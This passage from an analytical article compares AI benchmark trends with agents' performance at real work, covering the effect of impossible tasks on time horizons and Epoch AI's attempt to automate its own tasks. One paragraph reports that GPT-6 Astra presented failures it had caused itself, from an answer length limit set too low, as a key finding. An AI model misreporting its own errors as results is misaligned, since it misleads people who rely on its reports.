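The conversion is a bigger problem for the claim that the gap is growing, because an error in the slope of the benchmark trend looks exactly like a change in the gap, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate for the ECI.

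The objection about Anthropic is weaker. The ratios of 33 and 41 already compare each company's workplace data with its own models, so another company's lead can't explain them. A 33-fold difference in horizon would correspond to about 25 ECI points, but the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within a few points of each other in October. Another company's lead could explain part of the rise from 33 to 133, because the higher ratio uses the best model from any company.

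Anthropic's agents might still do better at work than their benchmark scores suggest. Testing this would require workplace data like OpenAI's, which Anthropic hasn't published. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The missing evidence leaves the question open and doesn't support a higher workplace horizon.

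Impossible tasks are the most serious problem for a horizon at 80% success. Researchers may ask an agent to fix something it can't access, or to implement an idea that can't work. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which halves the 80% horizon when β is 1. If 15% were impossible, the horizon would fall to a quarter. At 19.4%, the impossible tasks would account for the entire 33-fold gap, and above 20% no agent could reach 80%, so there would be no 80% horizon. The same would be true at exactly 20% unless an agent succeeded at every possible task. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, and would fall by less than 40% even if 19.4% of tasks were impossible.

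Impossible tasks could also explain why OpenAI's success curve became flatter. As agents improve, their results on shorter tasks approach the ceiling set by impossible tasks first, while their results on longer tasks still have room to rise. If 30% of the tasks in both bands were impossible, the 50% horizon on the remaining tasks would have doubled every 3.6 months, and the 80% horizon every 4.3 months. The 30% is hypothetical, though, and OpenAI may already have removed many such tasks by excluding uncertain outcomes. The best check would be for skilled people to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

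### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by testing models on work its employees already do, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the results in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65% of the requirements for a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

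The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Each mistake would have been easy to fix, but someone who trusted the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

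In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores were almost the same. The ECI is therefore an imprecise guide to performance at work, even for two models released at about the same time. The gap between benchmark scores and performance at work may vary widely between models, which makes a trend based on one company's agents harder to generalise.

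These scores can't be converted into a doubling time, because meeting 80% of the requirements on every task is different from completing 80% of the tasks. Epoch AI had also removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the average score down, which can understate progress. Hong and colleagues expect employees to hand over more tasks as AI meets the full standard for each one. A score that rises from 65% to 82% may save an employee some time on corrections, but the employee still has to find the mistakes.
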